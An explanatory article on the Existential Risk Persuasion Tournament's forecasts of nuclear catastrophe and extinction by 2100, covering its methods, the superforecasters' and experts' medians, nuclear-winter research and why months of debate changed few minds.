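# Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

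## How the tournament worked and what it asked about nuclear weapons

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition in which 169 people estimated how likely nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence, pathogens and other dangers were to kill a large part of humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it from June to October 2022. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of living humans within a five-year period, and extinction included any fall in world population to below 5,000. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions. The median superforecaster gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. The median nuclear expert gave 8% and 0.55%.

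In the summer of 2021, Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research identified the superforecasters, applied for money to run the tournament. Karger described their reasons in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), a podcast interview. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, and other writers were widely citing its table of his personal estimates of the risks to humanity. COVID-19 had then made one of those risks vivid. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what many people thought about such risks and found none.

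In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood…*, Beard, Rowe and Fox collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. But the people who made such estimates used different methods and often meant different things by the same words. Karger's team spent about six months writing definitions so that forecasters who gave different numbers would at least be disagreeing about the same event.

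### Who took part

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of FRI's posts swap the two figures, which cannot be right because 88 superforecasters answered the question on nuclear catastrophe. Of the experts who answered that question, 13 were nuclear specialists, 15 studied existential risk in general and 45 came from other fields. The median forecast for nuclear experts is therefore the middle one of 13 forecasts.

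FRI approached researchers in universities, companies and think tanks and asked its contacts to spread the word. It also publicly invited applications from anyone who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and offered $2,000 to $10,000 for at least three hours a week over three or four months. About 500 people applied. Two analysts, working separately, sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. FRI chose more specialists for the topics on which it had more questions, especially AI. Karger calls the group a convenience sample and does not present it as representative of experts in any field.

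About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report quoted by readers who commented on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, and many of its members worry about human extinction. Having many members in the sample could plausibly have raised the experts' AI forecasts. The effect on their nuclear forecasts is harder to guess. Ord, a prominent member of the movement, gave a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war by 2120. Existential catastrophe covers more outcomes than extinction alone, yet the nuclear experts' median forecast for extinction was more than five times as high. One commenter had expected a sample with so many effective altruists to give lower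 forecasts.

Other kinds of self-selection may have worked in the opposite direction. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks were not real, which would leave those who did take part somewhat more worried than superforecasters in general. Experts also dropped out at a higher rate, which a commenter on the announcement put at 51%, compared with 19% for superforecasters. Karger thinks this is a serious problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, but a smaller one for the final forecasts, because those who stayed changed their forecasts little.

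FRI also surveyed college graduates through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. In that survey, 478 people answered the questions on nuclear catastrophe and extinction. They did not take part in the tournament's debates.

### The nuclear questions

For the catastrophe question, participants estimated the probability that "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons" would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humans alive at the start of a five-year period, within that period. They gave separate estimates for the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. The five-year period had to start on or after June 15, 2022 and finish before the date in question. About eight billion people were alive in 2022, so the threshold was then roughly 800 million deaths. For the extinction question, participants estimated the probability that such incidents would end the species or leave fewer than 5,000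 people by each of the same three dates.

Deaths from nuclear winter (cooling and crop failure caused by soot from burning cities) counted along with deaths from the explosions, so a nuclear exchange that initially killed less than a tenth of humanity would count if the winter took the total past the threshold. FRI used a "but-for" test of causation. Nuclear weapons had to be substantially involved within the year before the event, and without them the event would not have happened or would have been extremely unlikely. To apply the test, FRI suggested on the question page imagining that the weapons had unexpectedly failed. If the event would have remained about as likely, nuclear weapons were not its cause. A conventional world war that killed a billion people would not count merely because one side also fired a single nuclear shell. A panel of experts would decide if reasonable people disagreed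 about whether the event had occurred.

FRI avoided the phrase "nuclear war" so that it could include attacks by terrorists and spare participants an argument over which uses of a weapon amount to a war. It left out accidents at power plants and fuel facilities, dirty bombs, weapons tests and the accidental detonation of a warhead, because its experts did not think these could plausibly cause a catastrophe. A deliberate launch in response to a false alarm still counted. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced such an alarm in 1983, when a warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles.

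All participants had to answer the questions on catastrophe and extinction. They also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. A few of the 45 were about nuclear weapons: whether one would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024 or 2030, how many warheads and nuclear powers there would be, and which country would first use a nuclear weapon against a nuclear-armed adversary or its ally. Few specialists answered these. Four forecast the use of a weapon, and one forecast the number of warheads.

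Before answering the catastrophe question, participants could read earlier estimates on the question page, including Ord's 1 in 1,000 and the results of a 2008 Oxford survey. The survey's respondents gave a 10% chance that nuclear wars would kill a billion people by 2100 and a 1% chance that they would end humanity. For nuclear terrorism, the figures were 1% and 0.03%. The page also listed the same four percentages from Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, for slightly different outcomes by 2117. The lowest figure came from Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, who in 2015 estimated a 0.005% chance that nuclear war would end humanity or permanently collapse civilisation by 2115.

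These numbers may have acted as anchors, starting points from which people adjust too little. The experts' 8% for catastrophe is close to the 10% they were shown, and both extinction medians fall inside the range that participants had seen. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he worried less about which experts had signed up because their forecasts resembled those in earlier surveys, but that resemblance is less reassuring when the forecasters had been shown the results of one.

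### Four rounds of forecasting

In the first stage, participants made forecasts individually, without seeing anyone else's. In the second, superforecasters and experts joined separate teams and could revise their forecasts. The expert teams mixed all the fields, so a nuclear specialist might discuss deterrence with people who worked on AI or pathogens. FRI then merged teams so that superforecasters and experts had to debate each other. In the last stage, participants saw other teams' forecasts and could revise their own again. The published medians come from this stage.

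Participants gave written reasons along with their numerical forecasts, and produced more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. The tournament took place on an online platform, with no required calls and no moderator to help two people find the point on which they disagreed. Karger, who followed the exchanges as they happened, found their quality very uneven, and the debate changed few minds.

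### Paying for forecasts about 2100

FRI could pay directly for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. It set aside money for bonuses and used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. In the best-known example, the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for exaggerating to 90%.

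This scheme can't work for the year 2100, because most participants will be dead by then, a small bonus so far away motivates no one, and after an extinction there would be nobody to pay. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed reciprocal scoring instead in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. This method pays forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. In the basic design, organisers split skilled forecasters at random into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The organisers can score the predictions as soon as both teams have answered.

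For long-run questions, each XPT participant gave their own forecast and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts in the field would say. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might think nuclear catastrophe by 2100 is 3% likely, and predict medians of 5% for superforecasters and 7% for nuclear experts. If the medians turn out to be 4% and 8%, she has missed each by one percentage point and scores better than a colleague who predicted 15% and 30%. She receives no payment for her own 3% forecast. The headline nuclear figures are medians of these unpaid personal forecasts, and FRI used the paid predictions mainly to study who understood the other participants best.

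Karger and colleagues use game theory to argue that predicting other people's opinions can bring forecasters closer to the truth. If a forecaster expects the other team to study the question carefully and answer honestly, the best prediction of that team's median is whatever careful study suggests, so the forecaster has a reason to do the same work. When everyone reasons this way, nobody gains by doing otherwise. But other arrangements can be just as stable. Forecasters might collude, or all settle without thinking on an obvious number, such as a published estimate on the question page, and the organisers need rules that make this impractical.

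The choice of target group also matters. Karger gives the example of predicting what a random New Yorker thinks about a complicated subject, where the best answer might be 50% whatever the truth is. If the target group shares a mistake, forecasters earn money by predicting that mistake. In an earlier experiment, Karger and his colleagues gave 1,500 members of the public short-run questions whose answers could be checked. A third stated their beliefs without pay, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for predicting the answers of superforecasters. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring works over months, but it cannot show that the method works over eight decades.

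### Medians and very small probabilities

FRI takes the median as each group's view, which keeps a few extreme answers from deciding the result. Suppose twelve specialists put extinction at 0.5% and a thirteenth says 50%. Their average is 4.3%, but their median is still 0.5%. The risk of faulty answers was real, since one participant recalled people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), which covers the first 38 questions to resolve, reports that median forecasts were more accurate than those of individual participants by about one standard deviation. However, a median hides the worried minority, whose views may matter a good deal to someone weighing the harm a disaster would do.

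No method of combining answers helps if people cannot put very small probabilities into numbers. According to Karger, most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, and all four headline nuclear figures fall below that range. Paying forecasters for accuracy helps little. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the superforecasters' extinction figure of 0.074% but reports the nuclear experts' 0.55% adds only about 0.00002 to the expected penalty. Karger and colleagues had listed the problem among ten challenges for such a tournament and suggested giving people practice with probabilities below 1%. Karger later said that FRI "went with the standard approach" when it asked for the numbers.

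A follow-up to the public survey showed how much the way a question is asked can affect the answers. Respondents had given a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause when asked for a percentage. FRI then gave the same sample a list of ten events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). FRI asked respondents to complete the phrase "1 in X" for extinction. The median answer was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than the first.

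FRI had changed both the format of the answer and the examples beside it, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The examples clearly had some effect, because when FRI later removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents picked the lowest probability that remained. Karger thought these respondents might have no feel for such low probabilities, or might be using the bottom of the scale, whatever it was, to mean "very unlikely".

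By September 2024 FRI had not tried the second format on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity under the 2023 announcement, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A commenter replied that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still be large. Such an effect would far exceed the roughly sevenfold gap between the nuclear extinction forecasts of 0.074% and 0.55%. In 2023 FRI made finding better ways to elicit low probabilities one of its research priorities, and in 2025 it still listed this as future work.

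## The nuclear forecasts and the case for each

The headline medians for 2100 belong to a larger set of final forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute published by group and by date.

| Group | People | Catastrophe by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
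| Nuclear experts | 13 | 1% | 3.4% | 8% | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Existential-risk experts | 15 (14 on extinction) | 1% | 3.08% | 7.24% | 0.03% | 0.17% | 0.7% |
| Other experts | 45 (44 on extinction) | 1.4% | 4% | 8% | 0.01% | 0.071% | 0.19% |
| Public survey | 478 | 4% | 6% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The three groups of experts gave nearly the same probability of nuclear catastrophe by 2100. Specialists in AI or pathogens gave 8%, as did the nuclear specialists, so the experts' higher figure does not seem to come from specialist knowledge of nuclear weapons.

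A forecast for 2100 is easier to judge as a yearly risk. If the risk in each year is r, the chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is (1 − r)^n. A total probability P over n years therefore corresponds to a yearly rate of

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

Over the roughly 78.5 years from June 2022 to the end of 2100, the superforecasters' 4% works out to about 0.05% a year, or one chance in 1,900, and the nuclear experts' 8% to about 0.11%, or one in 940. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports almost the same rates, though it lists 12 nuclear experts and FRI's own table lists 13. Its yearly rates for the 2030 and 2050 forecasts are also close to these, so both groups' medians imply a roughly constant yearly risk through 2100.

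That is a little surprising, because the tournament took place in the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Some participants argued that the war and tension between China and the United States made the next few years unusually dangerous. Others replied that people always give recent events too much weight. The medians barely reflect the first argument.

The extinction forecasts rise faster than they would if the annual risk were constant. The superforecasters' median extinction forecast for 2100 is 74 times their median for 2030, whereas their catastrophe forecast rises only eightfold. The nuclear experts' extinction forecast rises about 27-fold. Forecasters may have expected deadlier arsenals later in the century. Timing could also have contributed, since a war in 2029 would leave little time for the last survivors to die before the end of 2030.

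### Splitting the gap on extinction

Nuclear weapons could cause extinction only through a catastrophe, so an extinction forecast is roughly the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it leads to extinction. The superforecasters put extinction at 0.074% and catastrophe at 4%, which implies about a 1.9% chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The nuclear experts put extinction at 0.55% and catastrophe at 8%, which implies a chance of about 6.9%. The experts' extinction forecast was 7.4 times as high as the superforecasters' because their catastrophe forecast was twice as high and their implied chance of a catastrophe leading to extinction was 3.7 times as high.

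These ratios are only a rough guide, because the person with the median catastrophe forecast may not be the person with the median extinction forecast. For example, three forecasters might put catastrophe at 2%, 4% and 10%, and extinction at 0.2%, 0.004% and 0.02% respectively. Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast gives 0.5%, but their individual ratios are 10%, 0.1% and 0.2%, with a median of 0.2%. With 13 nuclear experts, such distortions could be large.

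The same division gives about 10% for the existential-risk experts and 2.4% for the other experts. The other experts therefore agreed with the nuclear specialists on the chance of catastrophe and were close to the superforecasters on what would follow. These figures fit FRI's suggestion that the two main groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of nuclear conflict. They would also fit a disagreement about how well small groups of survivors could feed themselves.

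The arguments for higher and lower forecasts come from summaries that the teams wrote of their own discussions. FRI's staff read these and picked out the points that seemed most common or most influential. Some participants contributed far more to the summaries than others, and arguments that nobody wrote down are missing. Teams reported what their members with high and low forecasts thought, and the later teams included both superforecasters and experts, so the summaries do not divide neatly into a case from each group.

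### Base rates

Forecasters often begin with the base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Most participants who gave a base rate for nuclear catastrophe said zero, since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and got one or two in 77 years, depending on whether they counted the two bombings separately. A few seem to have excluded the Second World War as too exceptional, which left no uses to count. One team noted that the choice could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

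Participants who favoured low forecasts started from the fact that nuclear powers went through the whole Cold War without fighting a nuclear war. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) puts the peak number of warheads in that period at over 70,000. The number has since fallen to about 12,500. A catastrophe would also take much more than a single use of nuclear weapons. Many participants thought it would require either a large number of weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter. Some ruled out terrorism as a cause because they could not see a terrorist group acquiring hundreds of warheads.

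However, 77 years without a catastrophe rules out only high yearly risks. Some participants used the "rule of three", a statistical shortcut for events that have never happened. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of no catastrophe in 77 years is (1 − p)^77. That chance is 5% when p is approximately 3/77, or 3.9% a year. A yearly risk that high would make a catastrophe by 2100 about 95% likely. The 3.9% figure is an upper bound, not a best guess, but it is more than 35 times the nuclear experts' rate and about 75 times the superforecasters'.

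The record also gives little reason to prefer one group's forecast to the other's. The chance of 77 years without a catastrophe is 96% at the superforecasters' yearly rate and 92% at the nuclear experts' rate. The rule also assumes that the risk was the same every year. In the late 1940s no country had enough weapons to kill a tenth of humanity, so the relevant record is shorter than 77 years and the upper bound is even higher.

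Counting uses of nuclear weapons gives a more worrying starting point. One wartime episode in 77 years is a rate of about 1.3% a year. At that rate, the nuclear experts' 0.11% implies that about one use in twelve would grow into a catastrophe, and the superforecasters' figure implies about one in 25. Neither assumption looks absurd, and one episode is too few to establish the true fraction.

### Near misses

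The absence of nuclear war so far is less reassuring if it was partly luck. Many participants brought up false alarms and crises, such as the Cuban missile crisis, in which major powers came close to nuclear war. One team said its members with higher forecasts gave more weight to Cold War near misses and to how leaders behaved leading up to them. Governments may also still be keeping other incidents secret.

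Some forecasters estimated the risk by counting the near misses and giving each a probability of ending in war. The result depends heavily on both the count and the probability. A forecaster who counted ten serious incidents in 77 years and gave each a 1% chance of having led to nuclear war would get a risk of about 0.13% a year, while one who counted 20 and gave each a 5% chance would get 1.3%. Both would then have to lower their estimates to exclude wars that would have killed less than a tenth of humanity.

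Participants who gave lower forecasts could point out that every one of these incidents ended without a nuclear explosion. If one officer had not dismissed an alarm, several others might have done so before anyone launched a missile, and a launch might not have led to an all-out war. But, like the clean record itself, a short run of near misses without war cannot rule out a substantial risk. If there were 20 independent near misses and none led to war, the chance of war from each could still have been as high as 15% by the rule of three. One team concluded that any adjustment for near misses was "going to end up being very subjective". Near misses are a good reason not to treat the base rate as zero, but they cannot be used to determine whether the yearly risk is nearer 0.05% or 0.11%.

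### Nuclear winter

The dispute over nuclear winter affects the forecasts more directly, because the blasts alone might not kill enough people to meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite two opposing results. Xia and colleagues estimated in August 2022, while the tournament was under way, that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Reisner and colleagues predicted that the fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects.

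In Xia and colleagues' largest scenario, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each strike cities and kill 360 million people directly. This is less than half the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, roughly 800 million deaths. The fires then put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, above the weather. By the end of the second year, 5.3 billion people are without food, and three to four years after the war, crops yield about 90% fewer calories.

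Their smaller scenarios fall on either side of the threshold. A war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each kills 27 million people directly and leaves 255 million without food, which is too few to count as a catastrophe. With 250 such weapons, the war kills 52 million directly and leaves 926 million without food, which would count. Forecasters who accept these estimates have to include regional wars among the possible causes of a catastrophe, while those who reject them may doubt that even a war between superpowers would be enough.

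The famine figures also depend on what people do. Xia and colleagues assume that international food trade stops, that people have eaten all stored food by the end of the first year, and that farmers don't switch to hardier crops. Under these assumptions, a war between India and Pakistan that produces 47 million tonnes of soot would leave 2.5 billion people without food. But Xia and colleagues also find that there would be enough for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. That much cooperation is unlikely after a nuclear war, but the actual death toll could be far below the headline figure. In the 150-million-tonne scenario, no amount of sharing would make up the shortage.

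#### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

Participants with doubts about nuclear winter questioned the models as well as the assumptions about food. Nobody has observed the effects of a nuclear war on the climate, and some participants asked whether volcanic eruptions were a good enough substitute. The models' results also depend on how many weapons explode, where and in what season. Some participants thought a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would.

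The most thorough recent review is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress commissioned. It traces the effects of nuclear war from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, crops and society. The committee did no modelling of its own, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. The committee found that scientists understand the climate part of this sequence fairly well. If enough soot reaches the stratosphere, it can block sunlight for years. Rain and other processes remove most soot at lower altitudes fairly quickly.

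The committee was much less sure about the steps before that. Researchers have poor data on how much burnable material modern cities contain, and do not know how rubble burns compared with standing buildings. They cannot predict well how far fires would spread, how much soot they would produce, how high the smoke would rise or how much of it rain would wash out as it rose. The later effects on food and society depend on human behaviour, which is at least as hard to predict. These uncertainties compound, and the National Academies concluded that they prevent precise estimates of the consequences of any given war.

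Part of the review supports the lower estimates. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in Xia and colleagues' largest, and assumes countries would use only about half their stockpiles. The committee also notes that many earlier studies modelled exchanges far larger than today's arsenals allow. But it did not calculate how much soot its own scenarios would produce, and it accepts that intense fires can carry smoke into the lower stratosphere. A forecaster could have read the review and kept either a high or a low estimate.

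Later work has begun to study the first part of the chain. In *COMBUST*, Uhl, Cook and colleagues (2025) mapped the burnable material in buildings and vehicles across the contiguous United States, in squares 250 metres wide. They explain that earlier studies had assumed 11 tonnes of fuel for each person in the developed world, although the true amount may vary greatly with wealth, population density and local building habits. Two of the team, Alan Robock and Owen Toon, are long-standing nuclear-winter researchers who were also among Xia's co-authors. Studies of the later effects still start from fixed amounts of soot. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), for example, uses simulations that begin with 5 or 150 million tonnes already in the atmosphere. Such a study can be right about the effects of that soot without establishing whether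 a real war would produce that much.

Some participants were suspicious of the modellers' motives. One team wrote that most research on nuclear winter seemed to come from people who had campaigned for arms control, but admitted that it could not tell which came first. Alarming results might well turn a scientist into a campaigner. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally predicted less. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025), who is more sympathetic to the civilian scientists, argues that the weapons laboratories have an institutional interest in nuclear war looking survivable for the attacker, but accepts that their criticisms can still be sound. Since both sides may be biased, their motives are a poor guide to how much soot would rise. A United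 Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

### Could anyone survive?

Even a terrible nuclear winter would have to kill almost everyone to count as extinction, and the best evidence for the lower forecasts is on this point. Participants expected a war between great powers to hit mainly the Northern Hemisphere, and they listed places that nobody would have much reason to bomb, including New Zealand, Madagascar, the highlands of Papua New Guinea and remote Pacific islands. One team observed that about 5,000 people live in Antarctica in summer, which is the tournament's threshold for extinction. Ten participants put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at exactly zero.

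The famine estimates support the same conclusion. In Xia and colleagues' worst scenario, more than a billion people still have food at the end of the second year. Australia does better than most countries because it relies heavily on wheat, which still grows well there in their model. In all the National Academies committee's scenarios, the explosions also occur in the Northern Hemisphere.

The Southern Hemisphere would not entirely escape the effects of a northern nuclear war. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand, considers soot from northern cities that cools both hemispheres and reduces rainfall, and assumes that the country loses all its trade, even with Australia. Xia and colleagues expect many refugees to head for Australia and New Zealand. One team thought most of the extinction risk came from an all-out war followed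 by a collapse so severe that only people in well-prepared shelters could survive. Even then, the team doubted the population would fall below 5,000 by 2100.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins judge that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. That is probably the best argument for a figure like the nuclear experts' 6.9%, since a damaged world might not survive a disease or a second war that an undamaged one would. But such an extinction might fail the tournament's but-for test if it came more than a year after the war. The published research gives serious support to the fear that a nuclear war could kill billions, but much less to the idea that one such catastrophe in fifteen would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

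### Shorter-run forecasts

The median forecast among 37 superforecasters was a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030. Among four nuclear experts, it was 4.5%. The expert sample is small, but it suggests that the groups disagreed less about whether someone would use a nuclear weapon than about how severe the consequences would be. Together with the groups' forecasts of catastrophe by 2030, these figures imply that superforecasters expected about one in eight such uses to become a catastrophe, while experts expected between one in five and one in four.

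Superforecasters and nuclear experts both thought Russia was the country most likely to be the first to use a nuclear weapon against a nuclear-armed adversary or its treaty ally by 2030. The forecast was 1% among 33 superforecasters and 1.87% among the four or five nuclear experts who answered. Participants most often mentioned a scenario in which Russia used a nuclear weapon after a defeat in Ukraine or a threat to Vladimir Putin's hold on power. A strike on Ukraine would not have counted, since Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and was not a treaty ally of a country that had them.

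The experts were more worried about South Asia than the superforecasters were. They gave India 0.9% and Pakistan 0.6%, while the superforecasters gave each 0.2%. The experts gave North Korea 0.89%, and the superforecasters gave it 0.35%. Both groups gave the United States 0.1%. Overall, the superforecasters put the chance of no such first use by 2030 at 97.3%, and the experts put it at 93.4%.

FRI reports the opposite pattern for the spread of nuclear weapons, with superforecasters expecting more of it than experts did. The evidence is very weak. Both groups expected 10 nuclear-armed countries in 2030, up from nine. For 2050, the median forecast was 11 among 36 superforecasters and 10 among three experts.

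The one nuclear expert who forecast the number of warheads expected 9,949 at the end of 2024 and 11,990 in 2040, compared with medians of 12,700 and 13,500 among 31 superforecasters. The expert's numbers may be lower because they leave out retired warheads waiting to be dismantled, which published totals of around 12,500 include. The expert's forecast rises by about 21% between 2024 and 2040, while the superforecasters' medians rise by only 6%.

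## Why debate changed few minds, and what later evidence shows

Months of discussion changed the two groups' views very little. In *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger (2023) reported "minimal convergence of beliefs", and he later told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion had been "largely a wash". The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the nuclear forecasts gives medians only from the final stage, so it does not show how far either group moved on nuclear weapons.

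Extinction caused by AI was one of the few questions on which the groups drew closer. Karger reports that the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38% and the AI experts' from 6% to 3%. The gap in percentage points more than halved, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger puts little weight on this convergence. The usual test of statistical significance treats forecasts as independent, which they were not after months of discussion, and news about AI safety at the time, rather than the superforecasters' arguments, might have reassured the experts.

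Karger saw some exchanges succeed when one participant pointed out a fact that another had overlooked, and the other revised a forecast. In less productive exchanges, an expert would cite Toby Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, and neither would change their mind. The main nuclear arguments were poorly suited to the more successful kind of exchange, because many participants already knew about the Cold War near misses and nobody could tell them how much soot burning cities would send into the stratosphere.

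### Fading effort

Superforecasters and experts first met in the third stage, when many participants were already tired of the tournament. One participant commented on FRI's announcement that people had been taking part for months and that, unlike in the earlier team stage, nobody had to post on the forum. The same participant thought other causes, including biases on both sides and loyalty to the original teams, did more to keep people from changing their minds. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls.

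Several more participants were readers of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, which discussed the results. One recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. Another had thought hard about the first round of forecasts, but lost interest when nobody on the team started a conversation, and asked to withdraw. A biology expert thought the tournament should have had fewer questions, and admitted going along with everyone else's forecasts on AI. If experts from other fields did the same on nuclear weapons, copying could partly explain why all three groups of experts gave similar figures for nuclear catastrophe.

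These are the memories of a few people who chose to comment, but FRI later tested the same explanation on disagreements about AI risk. It brought together 22 people, with one side putting the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25% and the other at 0.1%. Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants largely understood one another's arguments by the end but still converged very little.

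More effort might have changed more minds about nuclear weapons, where the groups started closer together. But another participant, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, thought the tournament's format had mostly handled disagreements of degree and had failed on AI, where people disagreed about fundamentals. The nuclear dispute was mainly one of degree, so thin discussion does not obviously explain why it persisted.

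### Distant dates and general outlook

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a psychological explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. An ideal Bayesian reasoner revises a belief in proportion to the evidence, which includes a well-informed opponent's forecast. Two such reasoners should therefore have moved closer over four months. Real people also look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and Karger and colleagues suggest that they do so more freely when a forecast concerns a distant date, because the risk of an embarrassing result is more remote.

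The evidence for this explanation comes from forecasts about AI. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. This pattern fits the explanation, but it could also reflect a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only after several decades.

The nuclear medians do not show the same pattern. If remote dates had made the experts less careful, their forecasts should have moved further from the superforecasters' for later dates. On catastrophe, the nuclear experts' median was 2 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 1.9 times for 2050 and 2 times for 2100. On extinction, the ratio fell from 20 to 12 to 7.4 over the same dates. This is only a weak test, because even for 2030, a forecaster who gives a 1% chance of catastrophe risks hardly more embarrassment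 than one who gives 0.5%.

Debate may also have changed few minds because the participants disagreed about the world in general. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high forecasts for one risk tended to give high forecasts for others. Karger suspects that some participants see the world as fragile, while others expect governments and societies to cope with whatever happens. An argument about warheads or soot would do little to change such an outlook. This would also explain why specialists in AI and pathogens were as worried about nuclear catastrophe as the nuclear specialists were.

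The correlation could also come from habits in using numbers. Someone who writes 1% to mean "very unlikely" will appear more worried about everything than someone who writes 0.01%. But the experts did not give higher figures for every risk. The two groups' forecasts of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, were almost identical, at about 0.004%. Forecasters can reasonably start from the record of past impacts for asteroids, but there is no comparable record for nuclear catastrophe. A difference in outlook would matter most where the record gives little guidance, and it fits the nuclear forecasts better than fatigue or remote dates do.

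### Predicting other people's forecasts

Since debate did not settle the disagreement, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) looked for other signs of who was more reliable. One possible sign was how well participants predicted the groups' forecasts, which is called reciprocal scoring. FRI reports that people who did this better also gave lower estimates of the risks. According to another FRI post, this skill tends to go with accuracy on short-range questions, but its connection with long-range accuracy is unclear.

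The association between accurately predicting others' forecasts and giving low forecasts oneself might have arisen without any insight into nuclear war. People often assume that others think as they do. Suppose three forecasters each expect both groups' medians to match their own forecast of nuclear catastrophe by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 4% and the nuclear experts' was 8%, so a forecaster who gives 3% misses by 1 and 5 percentage points. One who gives 20% misses by 16 and 12, and one who gives 0% misses by only 4 and 8. The most worried forecasters predict least accurately, whatever the true risk, because most participants gave low figures.

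Superforecasters also had an advantage at predicting one another. They had spent the second stage working only with other superforecasters, while the experts worked in mixed teams that gave them a poorer sample of opinion on nuclear risk. If the superforecasters' good scores came mainly from this familiarity, those scores would be no reason to prefer their 4% forecast to the experts' 8%.

### Accuracy since 2022

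Actual outcomes are a better test, and by mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had them for 38 questions, on subjects including nuclear weapons, bioweapons, energy and AI. It found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were nearly equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, too little to distinguish from chance. The results varied somewhat by subject, and experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI.

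Both groups were far more accurate than the educated members of the public whom FRI had surveyed, whose accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, at about the third percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. These rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen.

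FRI then divided the participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their forecasts for 2100. The most accurate group's estimates of long-run risks were not consistently higher or lower than the least accurate group's, and all the correlations were close to zero. This removes one appealing argument for the superforecasters' nuclear figures, that people with better forecasting records gave lower estimates of the risk. It also doesn't support the experts' figures.

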